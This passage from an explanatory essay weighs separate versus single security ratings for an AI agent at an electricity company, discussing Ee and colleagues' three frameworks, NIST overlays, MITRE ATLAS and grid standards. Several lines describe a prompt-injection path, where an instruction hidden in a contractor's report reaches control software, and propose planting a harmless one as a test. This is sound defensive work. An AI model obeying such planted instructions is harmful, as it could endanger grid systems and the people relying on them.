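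The company also can't use the single rating to decide on retention, because keeping records for a long time and deleting them quickly both protect a high-impact system. The separate rows show that the records' confidentiality matters most, so the company can choose a short retention period at the developer and document what it loses by doing so.

A useful record names a person and a date. For example, the chief engineer might accept the month without contractors' reports in March and agree to reconsider in June. If an accident happens in May, investigators can see that somebody weighed the risk and judge whether the reasons were good. But the company can't accept a risk on behalf of people outside it. Asking for more copies of the weights affects everyone a stolen model might harm, so the developer or a regulator has to make that decision.

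### From three approaches to separate overlays

Ee and colleagues' study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early version of this way of working. They argued in 2023 that no single framework could capture every risk from frontier AI, and proposed three overlapping ones:

- A functional approach lists what an organisation must achieve, such as clear responsibility for risks. The electricity company would use it to decide who may switch off the agent.
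- A lifecycle approach assigns security work to each stage, from design to daily operation. It would draw attention to the moment when the company accepts a new version of the model.
- A threat-based approach catalogues what attackers do. It would put the hidden sentence in a contractor's report on the list.

Each approach has a weakness that another partly covers. The functional approach can miss how an adversary gets around a control, and the lifecycle approach can omit issues that don't belong to a particular stage, such as insider threats. The threat-based approach is poor at anticipating unintended harm, such as damage from a faulty update.

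Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The promise to protect model weights did not fit NIST's AI risk framework and fitted better in its cybersecurity framework. An organisation that used only the AI framework could therefore have missed the risk of weight theft. They also found that the companies had promised a good deal of testing without tying the results to any release decision.

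The study compared ways of organising a developer's security work. It did not rate the weights, the service and each customer's use separately, or consider who would accept the remaining risk. Several later projects have moved in that direction. The study called for a catalogue of AI controls comparable to NIST's main catalogue, and NIST's unfinished overlays are the closest thing to one. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says the overlays will address particular components, such as training data, model weights and configuration settings, and particular uses. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* separates a single agent from several agents working together. If developers had their own volume, the electricity company and its supplier would start from different documents.

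The overlays still focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they would cover the company's records better than they would cover an agent that attacks someone else. For developers, NIST has proposed, "resources pending", linking its controls to draft guidance on misuse. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile comes closer to Ee and colleagues' idea of covering attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI.

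Some practical advice now uses the threat-based approach. Ee and colleagues wanted to expand ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the nonprofit MITRE. CISA now tells infrastructure owners to use ATLAS alongside MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks when working out how someone might attack them. None of these projects yet gives the company a finished method for rating parts and uses together and recording the risk it accepts.

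### Cost and gaps between owners

Separate ratings take a lot of work. Assessing the seven parts of a frontier system on three objectives for each of the company's three uses (maintenance, budgeting and the security team's search) requires 63 ratings, and someone has to revise them whenever the developer changes the model. A small utility may fill in the form once and never update it, in which case a single rating of "high" would have served it better.

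The more serious objection is that rating each part separately can miss dangers in the connections between them. The records team might rate contractors' reports as unimportant because they contain few secrets, while the engineers might rate the control software as vital and guard it well. Neither team has rated the path from the reports to the software, which is how a planted instruction would reach it.

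The electricity industry already faces this problem because it rates each grid control system separately as low, medium or high impact. The *CIP Roadmap* (2026) from NERC, which writes North America's mandatory grid standards, finds that most of the technology running the grid now falls outside the medium and high categories. The grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems and outside operators. Each low rating may be correct, but an attacker who disabled hundreds of these small systems at once could do great damage.

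Defenders of separate ratings can answer that a single rating would not close these gaps. An officer who rates the whole agent "high" has not examined the path from the contractor's report either, and the developer will still own the weights while the company owns the records. The company can also save effort by rating separately only where the result would change a control, so it does not need nine ratings for the data centre's cooling, which it can't influence.

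This reply addresses most of the cost but not the gaps. The company needs a minimum set of protections for every part, however low its rating, and one person responsible for the whole chain. Federal regulators approved a minimum of this kind for the grid's low-impact systems in March 2026, according to MRO's *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026), a presentation from the Midwest's grid reliability organisation. CISA also advises infrastructure owners to agree on responsibilities with the AI maker, the equipment supplier and any firm that connects the two.

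The person in charge can look for gaps by having someone plant a harmless false instruction in a contractor's report. The company then tracks the instruction through the agent, the draft, the engineer and the test rig. If it reaches the rig unnoticed, at least one owner was relying on another to catch it.
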